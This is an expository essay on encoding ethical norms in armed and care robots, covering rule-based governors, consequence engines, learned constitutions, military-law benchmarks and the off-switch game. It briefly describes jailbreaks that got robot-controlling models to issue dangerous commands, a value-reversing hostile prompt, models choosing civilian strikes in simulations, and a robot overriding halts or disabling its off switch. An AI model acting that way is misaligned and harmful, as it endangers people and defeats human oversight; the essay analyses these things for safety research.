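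The guilt from one attack is G = a × (H − θ). H is a weighted sum of the harm, plus any amount from the operator. θ is a threshold specific to the robot, and a is a scaling factor that is smaller for more important missions. In an example from Arkin and colleagues, an uncrewed helicopter bombs an enemy unit with no expected harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building.

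| Type of harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows are severity levels, not counts of people or buildings. Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so a programmer would have to treat the first row as a special case. H comes to 77. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and with θ at zero the guilt is 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

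That total was above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacked its next target with a missile and again caused unexpected noncombatant casualties. Its guilt total then reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon, though the helicopter could still do reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

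The designers say they chose the weights arbitrarily, so the structure of the formula matters more than the numbers. The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from harm beyond what the mission allowed. If an attack killed 20 noncombatants exactly as the robot had predicted, the robot's guilt score would not rise. The score therefore mostly measures how badly the robot's predictions have failed. This is worth measuring, since a robot that keeps misjudging its weapons should lose them, but "guilt" is a misleading name for it.

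The scaling factor a is harder to defend. It falls to 0.5 in a mission of high importance, so the same mistake counts for less and the robot keeps its weapons for longer. A robot that misjudges blast damage is no more reliable in an important mission, even though commanders may accept more harm to civilians for an important target. The adaptor also does not correct the cause of the mistake. The designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

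### Two ways to overrule the governor

Another component, the responsibility advisor, lets people overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin compared the negative override to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot". The positive override permits an attack that the robot has refused but its operator insists on. The advisor first shows the operator the reasons for the refusal, and two people must then approve the attack. The system also sends a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hopes will discourage illegal attacks.

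Arkin and colleagues describe their ethical prohibitions as "inviolable", but the prohibitions bind only the machine, because two people who agree can use the positive override to order an unlawful attack. The design prevents them from doing this by accident and keeps a record of the machine's refusal. Whether people should have this override is a question about deference.

### Predicting consequences instead of matching rules

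Arkin's governor compares a situation with a list of written constraints. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a different design, called a consequence engine, which predicts the outcome of each possible action and then chooses among them. It simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and rates the danger each action would pose to everyone from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

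The paper's example is a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

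The robot then chooses its action by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead right and accepts a minor collision.

The team tried this with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. A second robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not detect. The consequence engine ran every half second, predicted 10 seconds ahead and could compare about 30 actions in that time. The ethical robot always avoided the hole when it was alone. When one other robot was in danger, the ethical robot always intercepted it in time.

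The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved both of them 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither of them 14 times.

The robot had time to save only one of the two others. Winfield (2014) explains in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that it sometimes dithered. It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither. The rule gave it no reason to prefer either robot, and its controller did not commit it to a choice once made. When it succeeded, it was because small differences between runs had put one robot in danger slightly earlier.

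Winfield deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because he thought ethicists should write it rather than engineers. A reader replied that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already solved the problem in a novel, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it. That rule would probably have saved one robot in most of the failed runs. Who deserves rescue first may be a question for ethicists, but no plausible ethical theory supports saving nobody.

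Winfield and Vanderelst, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, contrast this simulation-based approach with approaches that verify statements in logic. The advantage of simulation is that nobody has to write a rule about holes and distracted pedestrians, because the danger emerges when the robot simulates both. But a person wrote the danger scale and the rule for choosing between outcomes, so these are still explicit norms. A moral philosopher quoted in Winfield and colleagues' 2019 article grants only that such a robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences.

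The experiment also made prediction much simpler. The team told the robot where the hole was and tracked every robot with a system in the room. The robot that played the person drove straight ahead unless it met an obstacle. A man who steps out of a doorway could raise his hands, run or shoot, and a consequence engine would have to estimate how likely each of these was before comparing the robot's options.

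### Rules with "unless" clauses

Recent work has returned to written rules, in a form that is easier for people who are not programmers to read and argue about. SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each has a default and may have exceptions:

IF condition 0 THEN action 0, UNLESS condition 1 IN WHICH CASE action 1, UNLESS condition 2 IN WHICH CASE action 2.

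A later exception overrides an earlier one. For example, a care robot should share a patient's medical data when asked for it, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authority to see it. In either case, the robot should refuse and explain why.

That rule comes from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working, an approach engineers call run-time enforcement. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, an enforcer determines which actions the rules require, and an executor turns those actions into tasks that take priority over the robot's planned tasks. The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre.

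In 750 randomly generated test cases, the enforcer always produced the action that the rules required. The delay averaged 76 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. A person walks about ten centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so the delay would probably not be the obstacle even in an armed encounter. The rule engine's processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but realistic rule sets are small. The larger of the team's two reference sets had 39 rules.

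These tests measured whether the software followed its nine rules but could not measure whether the rules were good, because the correct answers came from the same rules. The team also simulated the robot's perception. The enforcer ran on a separate computer that communicated with the robot over WiFi, and Winfield's robot depended on a laptop in the same way. A field agent would need to carry such software on board, or it would lose its norms whenever it lost its connection.

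One of the nine rules behaves in a way that a reader might not expect. If a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
- If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

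In the formal version, the software reaches an exception only if the ones before it also apply. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts herself doing so, the exception for doing fewer than expected does not apply, so the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. Still, a nurse who read the rule in English would probably expect an alert.

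### Fuzzy norms

The conditions in these rules are either true or false, but many of the words in them apply by degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) therefore uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In its example, a patient asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot opens them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it refuses unless she is highly distressed. The paper also replaces "unless", which logicians interpret in more than one way, with a sequence of "if", "else if" and "else".

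The robot estimates distress from the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It first rates how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high". A table of rules then assigns each combination of labels a distress level D of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). Each rule has a weight w, which is the worst fit among its four readings, and the final score is the weighted average:

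distress = Σ(w × D) ÷ Σw

Suppose one rule for medium distress has a weight of 0.55 and one for high distress has a weight of 0.45. The score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635, the same value as in the paper's illustration. This exceeds the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains.

This method makes the grading visible, and a designer can adjust it for a particular patient, but the action is still all or nothing. An undressed patient loses her privacy if her score rises from 0.59 to 0.61. The same abrupt change would be far more serious if the score were for hostility and the action were to fire.

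A fuzzy score is also not a probability, as Assadi and Inverardi emphasise. A score of 0.635 means that the word "distressed" describes the patient fairly well, not that there is a 63.5% chance that she is distressed. Fuzzy logic might therefore suit a word such as "aggressive", because people can be more or less aggressive. It does not help with an unidentified object in someone's hand, because the object is either a gun or not. In that case the robot needs the probability that the object is a gun, taking the base rate into account.

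### A rule for the man in the doorway

A designer who wanted the robot in the corridor to behave like a careful police officer might write this rule:

Under one such rule, if the leader orders the robot to stop a person, the robot must warn the person over the loudspeaker and block the corridor, unless the person is aiming a weapon at someone, in which case it must fire.

The rule defines "stop him" in advance and allows the weapon only against an apparent threat to life. But it does not cover the actual situation, in which nobody knows what the man is holding. The software has to record "aiming a weapon" as either true or false. If it records "true", the robot shoots a man who may be holding a phone, and if "false", the robot walks up to a man who may be about to shoot the team.

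The designer could add a final exception: "unless the robot cannot identify the object, in which case hold fire and tell the team to take cover". In the format that De Sanctis and colleagues use, that exception would never take effect, because the software would reach it only after recording that the man was aiming a weapon. By then it would have identified the object, rightly or wrongly, so the test for uncertainty has to come first. An automatic check that treated the two conditions as unrelated would probably miss the mistake.

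Arkin's governor applies its certainty threshold before any other rule and rules out an attack if the threshold isn't met. This protects the man only if the certainty figure accounts for the base rate in this building, which a detector's raw score may not do.

### What inspection can and cannot find

The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can examine them. Lawyers can read a constraint before a mission and object to it. If a robot wrongly kills someone, investigators can look for a false statement, a missing rule or a badly chosen threshold, and engineers can correct the fault and rerun the case. Software can also search the rules for contradictions. The tools De Sanctis and colleagues used can check, for instance, that the rules never require the robot to open and close a door at the same time.

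Such checks mostly cover the logic, which is the easier part. In the military simulations, the arena experiment and the 750 tests of the care robot, the researchers supplied much of what a working robot would have to perceive for itself. If a governor's evidence module records a shepherd with a rifle as a combatant, every later step can work correctly and the robot will still kill him.

Some of the words in the rules need as much scrutiny as the rules themselves. Both "within the kill zone" and "hostile" can appear in a formula, but while the first is a matter of coordinates, a programmer has to define the second by things a sensor can detect, such as holding a weapon or moving towards the team. That definition decides who is in danger from the robot, and a lawyer who reviewed only the written rules would never see it. Experts can also disagree about the written rules. De Sanctis and colleagues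 asked four academics to review their nine rules, and the four disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protected the patient's autonomy or simply complied with the law.

Developers also find it hard to know when a set of rules is complete. De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot's state as ethically acceptable when it triggers none of their rules. They explicitly assume that the rules cover everything relevant, but acknowledge that they may not. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can occur in more than a million combinations, too many for any team of experts to discuss. Tests cannot reveal a missing rule if their correct answers come from the existing rules.

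In Arkin's design, omitting a prohibition is more dangerous than omitting an obligation. If an obligation to fire is missing, the robot does not fire, which is usually the safer error. But if the designers protected hospitals and forgot ambulances, an obligation to engage enemy convoys could lead the robot to attack an ambulance travelling in one. Written rules are therefore most dependable when they forbid force on grounds that a machine can measure well, such as its distance from a hospital or the absence of a recent human command. They are much less dependable for deciding that a particular person is a threat.

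## Norms learned by training, and how they are tested

Unlike a rule checker, which can handle only what its rules cover, a language model produces an answer to anything a user describes, and a vision-language model does the same for pictures. Robot makers now use such models as planners, which turn a spoken request and a camera image into a series of steps. A planner's norms come partly from its training and partly from the instructions it receives while it works.

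### How norms get into a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text includes military manuals, court judgments, film scripts and internet arguments, so the model learns many norms about force, some of them contradictory.

Developers then try to make the model favour the norms they want. They can show it examples, such as an order to shoot a prisoner followed by a refusal, and train it to imitate them. They can also use feedback. People compare two of the model's responses, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

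P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. If "warn him" scores 2 and "shoot him" scores 1, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the warning 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses. The outcome depends on who made the comparisons, and probably few of those people have ever searched a building for a gunman.

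Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses, and the results become training data.

An operator can also put norms in the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. This needs no training, so a unit could change the instructions between missions, much as it changes its rules of engagement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes robot constitutions of this kind, which are rules in plain English at the start of the prompt.

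### Compared with a rule checker

A trained model handles unforeseen cases better than written rules do. If its instructions protect hospitals but don't mention ambulances, a language model will usually treat ambulances as protected too, because its training text covers them. But nobody can list in advance the cases in which it will fail to extend a protection this way.

Learned norms are also harder to inspect. Lawyers can read a constitution, but the robot's behaviour depends on how the model's billions of parameters process that text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can examine it, though it is not a reliable explanation of the model's behaviour.

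Engineers can prove that a rule checker, given its inputs, never permits what its rules forbid, but they can only test a trained model on samples. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the robot will meet.

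### Rules generated from pictures of accidents

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write rules for robots, aiming to cover practical hazards better than Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics do. They began with ordinary images from robots and from people wearing cameras. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new image and wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the table. The model also wrote rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", to prevent the bad outcomes.

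This produced a very long list. A merging procedure kept only the rules that the constitution did not already cover and that did not conflict with the others. In an amending procedure, a model generated a case in which a rule would give a bad result, added an exception, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. An amendment allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

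The team's ASIMOV benchmark measures agreement with human judgement. The model sees a situation and an instruction, and has to answer whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match the labels people gave, of which there were 1,140. The team also ran a hostile version, in which the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. These are results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, published in March 2025:

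| Constitution | Ordinary prompt | Hostile prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, merged | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules, merged and amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% averages the scores under an ordinary prompt and a hostile one. With the ordinary prompt, the best constitution in the table raised the model's score by only about four points, and the 32 unamended rules lowered it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, because asking whether something is "undesirable" is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule. The large gain came under the hostile prompt, which suggests that a detailed constitution is mainly useful as a safeguard in case someone corrupts the model.

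The best constitution runs to nearly 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel, and a robot would have to process it with every request. A list of 32 rules drawn from science fiction is a twenty-fourth as long and averaged 82.3%. A companion project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), reported 79.4% agreement with human preferences without a constitution and 95.8% with the best generated one. The decisions that robots and AIs make in the original stories agreed with people only 21.2% of the time. Both the questions and the rules came from science fiction, which probably raised the score with the constitution.

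In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model with a constitution objected to cutting a banana because it was a fragile item. Written rules have a familiar tendency to misfire like this, and having a language model interpret them did not prevent it. The benchmark's questions also mostly concern everyday dangers, such as knives, ladders and stoves. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that general common sense is insufficient for specialised physical work, and deciding whether to shoot someone is highly specialised.

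### How a model might read "stop him"

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a language model as its planner. The planner receives the leader's two words, the camera image, the "threat" label and its makers' prompt. In ordinary writing, "stop him" usually means catching someone or getting in his way, so the likeliest plan is to shout a warning and block the corridor. A plan to fire becomes more likely if the prompt describes the robot as part of an assault team and lists the weapon first among its tools. It also becomes more likely if the leader shouts "drop him" instead, or if the label reads "armed male", since the planner is then unlikely to treat the object as a possible phone. One of DeepMind's generated constitutions includes a rule to seek clarification when instructions are unclear, which would help here. But it also includes a rule to follow instructions carefully, and it does not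 specify which rule takes priority when a leader is shouting.

These are guesses about one scene, but models are sensitive to wording. The one-paragraph hostile prompt cut the agreement of the model without a constitution from 83.6% to 33.6%. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same shout could produce different plans on two occasions. Stronger models have difficulty with unstated meaning too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a benchmark, PRISM, in which working out what people had left unsaid was "a significant bottleneck for all model families".

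### Red lines and grey zones

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines how three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, choose targets in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Every turn, the model chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 30 and gave reasons for them. Another prompt then summarised the events and started the next turn. Each model played ten games set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

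Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians (such as a port or a power station), and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counts a civilian strike as crossing a legal red line. Dual-use strikes are in a grey zone because they may be lawful if the attacker has properly weighed the civilian harm.

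To score moral harm, he gave each civilian and dual-use target a simulated casualty value, the average number of civilian deaths in three comparable attacks from a database of real conflicts. A bridge has a value of 5, a railway station 30, a hospital 210 and a residential city 221. A model's mean value is the average over all the civilian and dual-use strikes it chose. The results, published in October 2025, were as follows:

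| Measure | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

All three models crossed the red line in some simulations, although military targets and peaceful actions were always among the options. Harm also rose as the crises went on, which a test that put each question to a model only once would have missed. The mean casualty value across the models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

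The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. For the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between Gemini and Llama was statistically reliable. The models did not differ reliably in dual-use strikes, and region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes.

Six countries, each with three actions per turn for 14 turns, can make 252 choices per simulation. Picking at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes, compared with Llama's 3.47. All three models therefore clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for a rule that allows no exceptions.

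The mean casualty value can fall when a model does more damage. A model that bombs only one hospital scores 210, but if it also bombs 20 bridges, its score falls to about 15. Drinkall's other harm measure avoids this problem by using the worst strike in each simulation. Llama also did worst on that measure.

Drinkall acknowledges several limits of the simulation. Offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to use them, and apart from changing the region, he did not test how different wording would have affected their choices. The casualty values come from a handful of past attacks and do not account for the time of day, warnings or how crowded a place was. No human officers went through the same crises, so we cannot tell whether the models did worse than people would. The simulation also left out uncertain information. The models played a government choosing from a menu of options,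 which is a very different task from guiding a robot through a building.

### A newer test with newer models

Drinkall's three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine others in January and February 2026, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Each model drafted a plan for a commander. Three language models then marked the plans against checklists written by experts in military law. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a plan respected.

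Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that failed to identify more of the legal constraints also broke more of them, which suggests that many violations happen because the model misses the constraint. Consistent with this, compliance rose by 2.5 to 5.5 points when models reasoned before answering.

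Refusing to answer turned out to be a poor sign of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, but Claude complied with the law more often when it did answer. (Whether suppliers should build refusals into military models at all is a dispute about control.)

The small models matter most for a field agent, because they can run on board when the link is down. On a gaming laptop, the three small models took 27 to 31 seconds per decision. A man walking at an ordinary pace would cover the corridor's 12 metres in about nine seconds. Compressing the models cut the decision time to 17 to 20 seconds but made them follow their norms less often. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Two of the three small models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

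The ranking of the leading models may be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both ranked and used as judges. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 cases and found that they disagreed in 7% to 15% of them. That is as large as the differences between the leading models, although a majority vote of three judges should reduce the error. The gap between large and small models is far too wide for judging errors to explain.

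### DARPA's programme of the same name

DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, has a program called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which is unrelated to DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. In December 2024 the agency announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The contractors are to develop ways of testing autonomous weapons, but not to build any weapons or the software to run them.

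The programme aims to quantify how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to perform in it. The contractors are building software that generates many increasingly difficult versions of a scenario. Such a generator might start with a man in a well-lit doorway holding a phone to his ear, then dim the lights, put a child behind him and cut the radio link.

Measuring difficulty is useful because a score of 90% on easy cases can be worse than 70% on hard ones. It is less clear whether a single number can capture difficulty. Dim light makes a man harder to see, while a child's presence makes the decision harder even for someone who sees everything, and a combined score would hide which of these caused the robot to fail. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, also describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work, which is a problem for the benchmark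 when the commander intends something wrong.

The announcement and the programme page contain no results. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and admitted that nobody knew whether it was possible.

### Why a good score may not carry over to the field

The robot in the corridor has to see the man, judge what is happening and act in time. A written question tests only the judgement, because it already describes the scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on video as well as text, using ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to DeepMind's original benchmark. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at recognising the type of danger in a written scene. On video, Claude's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower, while Gemini's fell less. The best score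 for judging whether a proposed action was safe was 74%.

Models found it even harder to follow instructions about the robot's physical limits. For example, the team told models that their robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms and asked them to point to objects it could safely pick up. They broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, though they could probably have explained in words why a robot should not lift a box that is too heavy for it.

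Timing is another difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. That is impressive for a video model, but a running man covers about four metres in that time. The model also only had to identify the moment, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that tests of this kind still lack end-to-end timing on real robots, which would include the delay before the machine moves.

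Plans get worse gradually as information goes missing, then sharply. Li and colleagues removed sentences from their scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the information conflicted. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the other, whereas a careful officer would have slowed down or asked. In the corridor, the "threat" label and a blurry image of what may be a phone conflict in the same way.

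Deception is worse than noise because an enemy can keep trying until something works. Sermanet and colleagues describe earlier experiments, known as RoboPAIR, in which an attacker reworded requests until models that controlled robots issued dangerous commands, and the attacks succeeded every time. Some deceptions can cause harm without making the robot break any rule. For example, a robot told that the bomb on its back is a cake can deliver it while obeying every rule in its constitution.

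Test designers have started to close some of these gaps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human when it is uncertain. Asking a human when uncertain is close to what the robot in the corridor needs. The announcement gives no scores, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that the benchmark lacks sudden faults and disturbances.

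A low score on a written test is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model recommends bombing hospitals, it is unfit to guide an armed robot, and buyers can reject it without further testing. A model that scores 92% still needs a harder test, with real cameras, time limits and people trying to fool it.

### The model proposes and a checker disposes

Since trained models are flexible and rule checkers are dependable, several designers combine them. A language model interprets the situation and proposes an action, and a separate rule checker permits or blocks it. This design has the same structure as the ethical governor, but the language model replaces the older controller.

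*LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer with three gates that can be added to almost any robot whose planner is a general-purpose model. The planner and gates share one safety policy, so engineers have only one document to maintain, but a mistake in it affects the planner and every gate. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a guarded module that compares every command with a constitution before the robot's body receives it. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands from the RoboPAIR experiments, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checking model caught five of the seven. With the best prompts or constitutions, it caught all seven. But every command in the test was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

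The safety brain is a trained model, so it cannot offer the guarantees of an explicit rule checker. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes. The layers need to fail in different cases, as with the paired detectors on the street patrol. Suppose a planner proposes an unlawful shot in 8% of difficult cases and a checker misses 10% of those shots. If their errors are unrelated, 0.8% of difficult cases end in an unlawful shot. If both rely on the same camera and the same false "threat" label, the figure could be close to 8%.

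For the robot in the corridor, the explicit part should therefore cover conditions that do not depend on how the robot classifies the man from camera images. It could block any shot unless a team member has pressed a physical switch within the last few seconds. The planner would then be unable to fire without that press, however it interpreted "stop him". The switch has to be wired directly to the checker. If the planner relayed the authorisation instead, it could misinterpret the leader's words as permission to fire and report to the checker that a human had authorised the shot.

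## Deference: when the agent should obey, ask, refuse or stop

A switch that a team member has to press before each shot prevents a misread order from becoming a killing. It does not settle how the robot should treat every other order, or what it should do if someone presses the switch for a bad reason. Those are questions about deference, the agent's disposition to let a human's judgement settle what it does. Deference covers four acts:

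- carrying out an order
- asking what an order means, or whether the person really wants it done
- declining an order
- stopping when told to.

A robot can be good at some of these and bad at others. One that refuses an order to shoot a child disobeys without harming anyone, but one that ignores a shout of "cease fire" may be about to kill someone.

### Anyone may halt force, but not everyone may command it

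A sensible rule therefore makes force easier to stop than to start. Any member of the team may halt the robot's use of force at any time, for any reason. The robot should obey an order to use force only if the order comes from someone entitled to give it and the force is lawful. Arkin's design has a similar asymmetry, since one person can press "don't shoot" but two are needed to override the governor when it has blocked an attack.

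The rule exists because, when a human gives the wrong order, a mistaken shot cannot be undone, whereas after a mistaken halt the team can usually order the shot again a second later or fire themselves.

The hard cases are when stopping could also cause a death. Suppose a robot is standing over a wounded officer in a hallway, firing at a gunman who keeps trying to reach her. A colleague who cannot see the gunman shouts "cease fire". If the robot stops, the wounded officer may die.

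Designers can remove part of the difficulty by making it possible to stop the robot's use of force without shutting down the whole machine. Cutting power to a legged robot would make it collapse, perhaps onto the officer. A halt should lock the weapon and leave the legs working, so the robot can keep shielding her with its body.

That does not help if only the shots are keeping her alive. The robot could ignore halts that it judges to be mistaken, but this saves lives only if it judges well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force gives 100 halts. Ninety save someone the robot was about to shoot wrongly, and ten lead to the death of someone it was protecting. If the robot always obeys, 10 people die. If it can tell good halts from bad ones 80% of the time, it ignores 18 of the good ones and obeys 2 of the bad ones, so 20 people die. To do better than always obeying, it would have to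 be right more than 90% of the time, in the confused scenes where sensors do worst.

If half of all halts were mistaken, the same arithmetic would favour the robot's judgement, so the case for the rule depends partly on how often the team's halts are correct. Another reason to keep the rule is that the team needs to be able to stop a malfunctioning robot, and cannot tell it from one that is right to ignore a halt.

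Any member of the team should be able to halt the robot, and each could wear a button for doing so. A stranger's shout should not work as a command, because a gunman can shout "cease fire" too, but it may be important information. If a man in a doorway calls out that he lives there, both the robot and the team leader have a reason to reconsider.

### What asking is worth

A halt is useless if the robot prevents people from using it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine that tries to maximise value for a person would do best by letting her switch it off. The robot in the game can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

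The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If she judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking her is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or of holding, 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

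Suppose the robot is considering a shot at the man in the doorway. Compared with holding fire, the shot is worth +10 if he is about to kill someone, which has a probability of 0.6, and −20 if he is harmless, which has a probability of 0.4. (A real designer would find it very hard to justify any such numbers.)

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
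| Hold | | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Ask a judge who is right 90% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |
| Ask a judge who is right 70% of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 | 1.8 |

Asking also takes time. If the delay lowers the value of asking by 2 points, asking the 90% judge is still worth 2.6, but asking the 70% judge is worth −0.2, slightly worse than holding. Without a delay, asking a judge who is right with probability p is worth 14p − 8, so she has to be right more than 57% of the time for asking to beat holding. With the 2-point delay, she has to be right more than 71% of the time.

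The robot's confidence matters as much as the judge's skill. If the robot puts the probability that the man is dangerous at 0.9, acting at once appears to be worth 7 and asking the 70% judge only 5.7, so it would shoot without asking. If the true probability is 0.6, that shot is really worth −2. A detector that ignores the base rate makes this error, so bad calibration can lead a robot to act wrongly without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

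They accept that deferring is sometimes a mistake. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

### What the game assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot pursues the human's interests, that the two interact only once, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They point out that with other sources, a robot might do better by disabling the off switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself. They also make the convenient assumption that human mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which may not hold for people under fire. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

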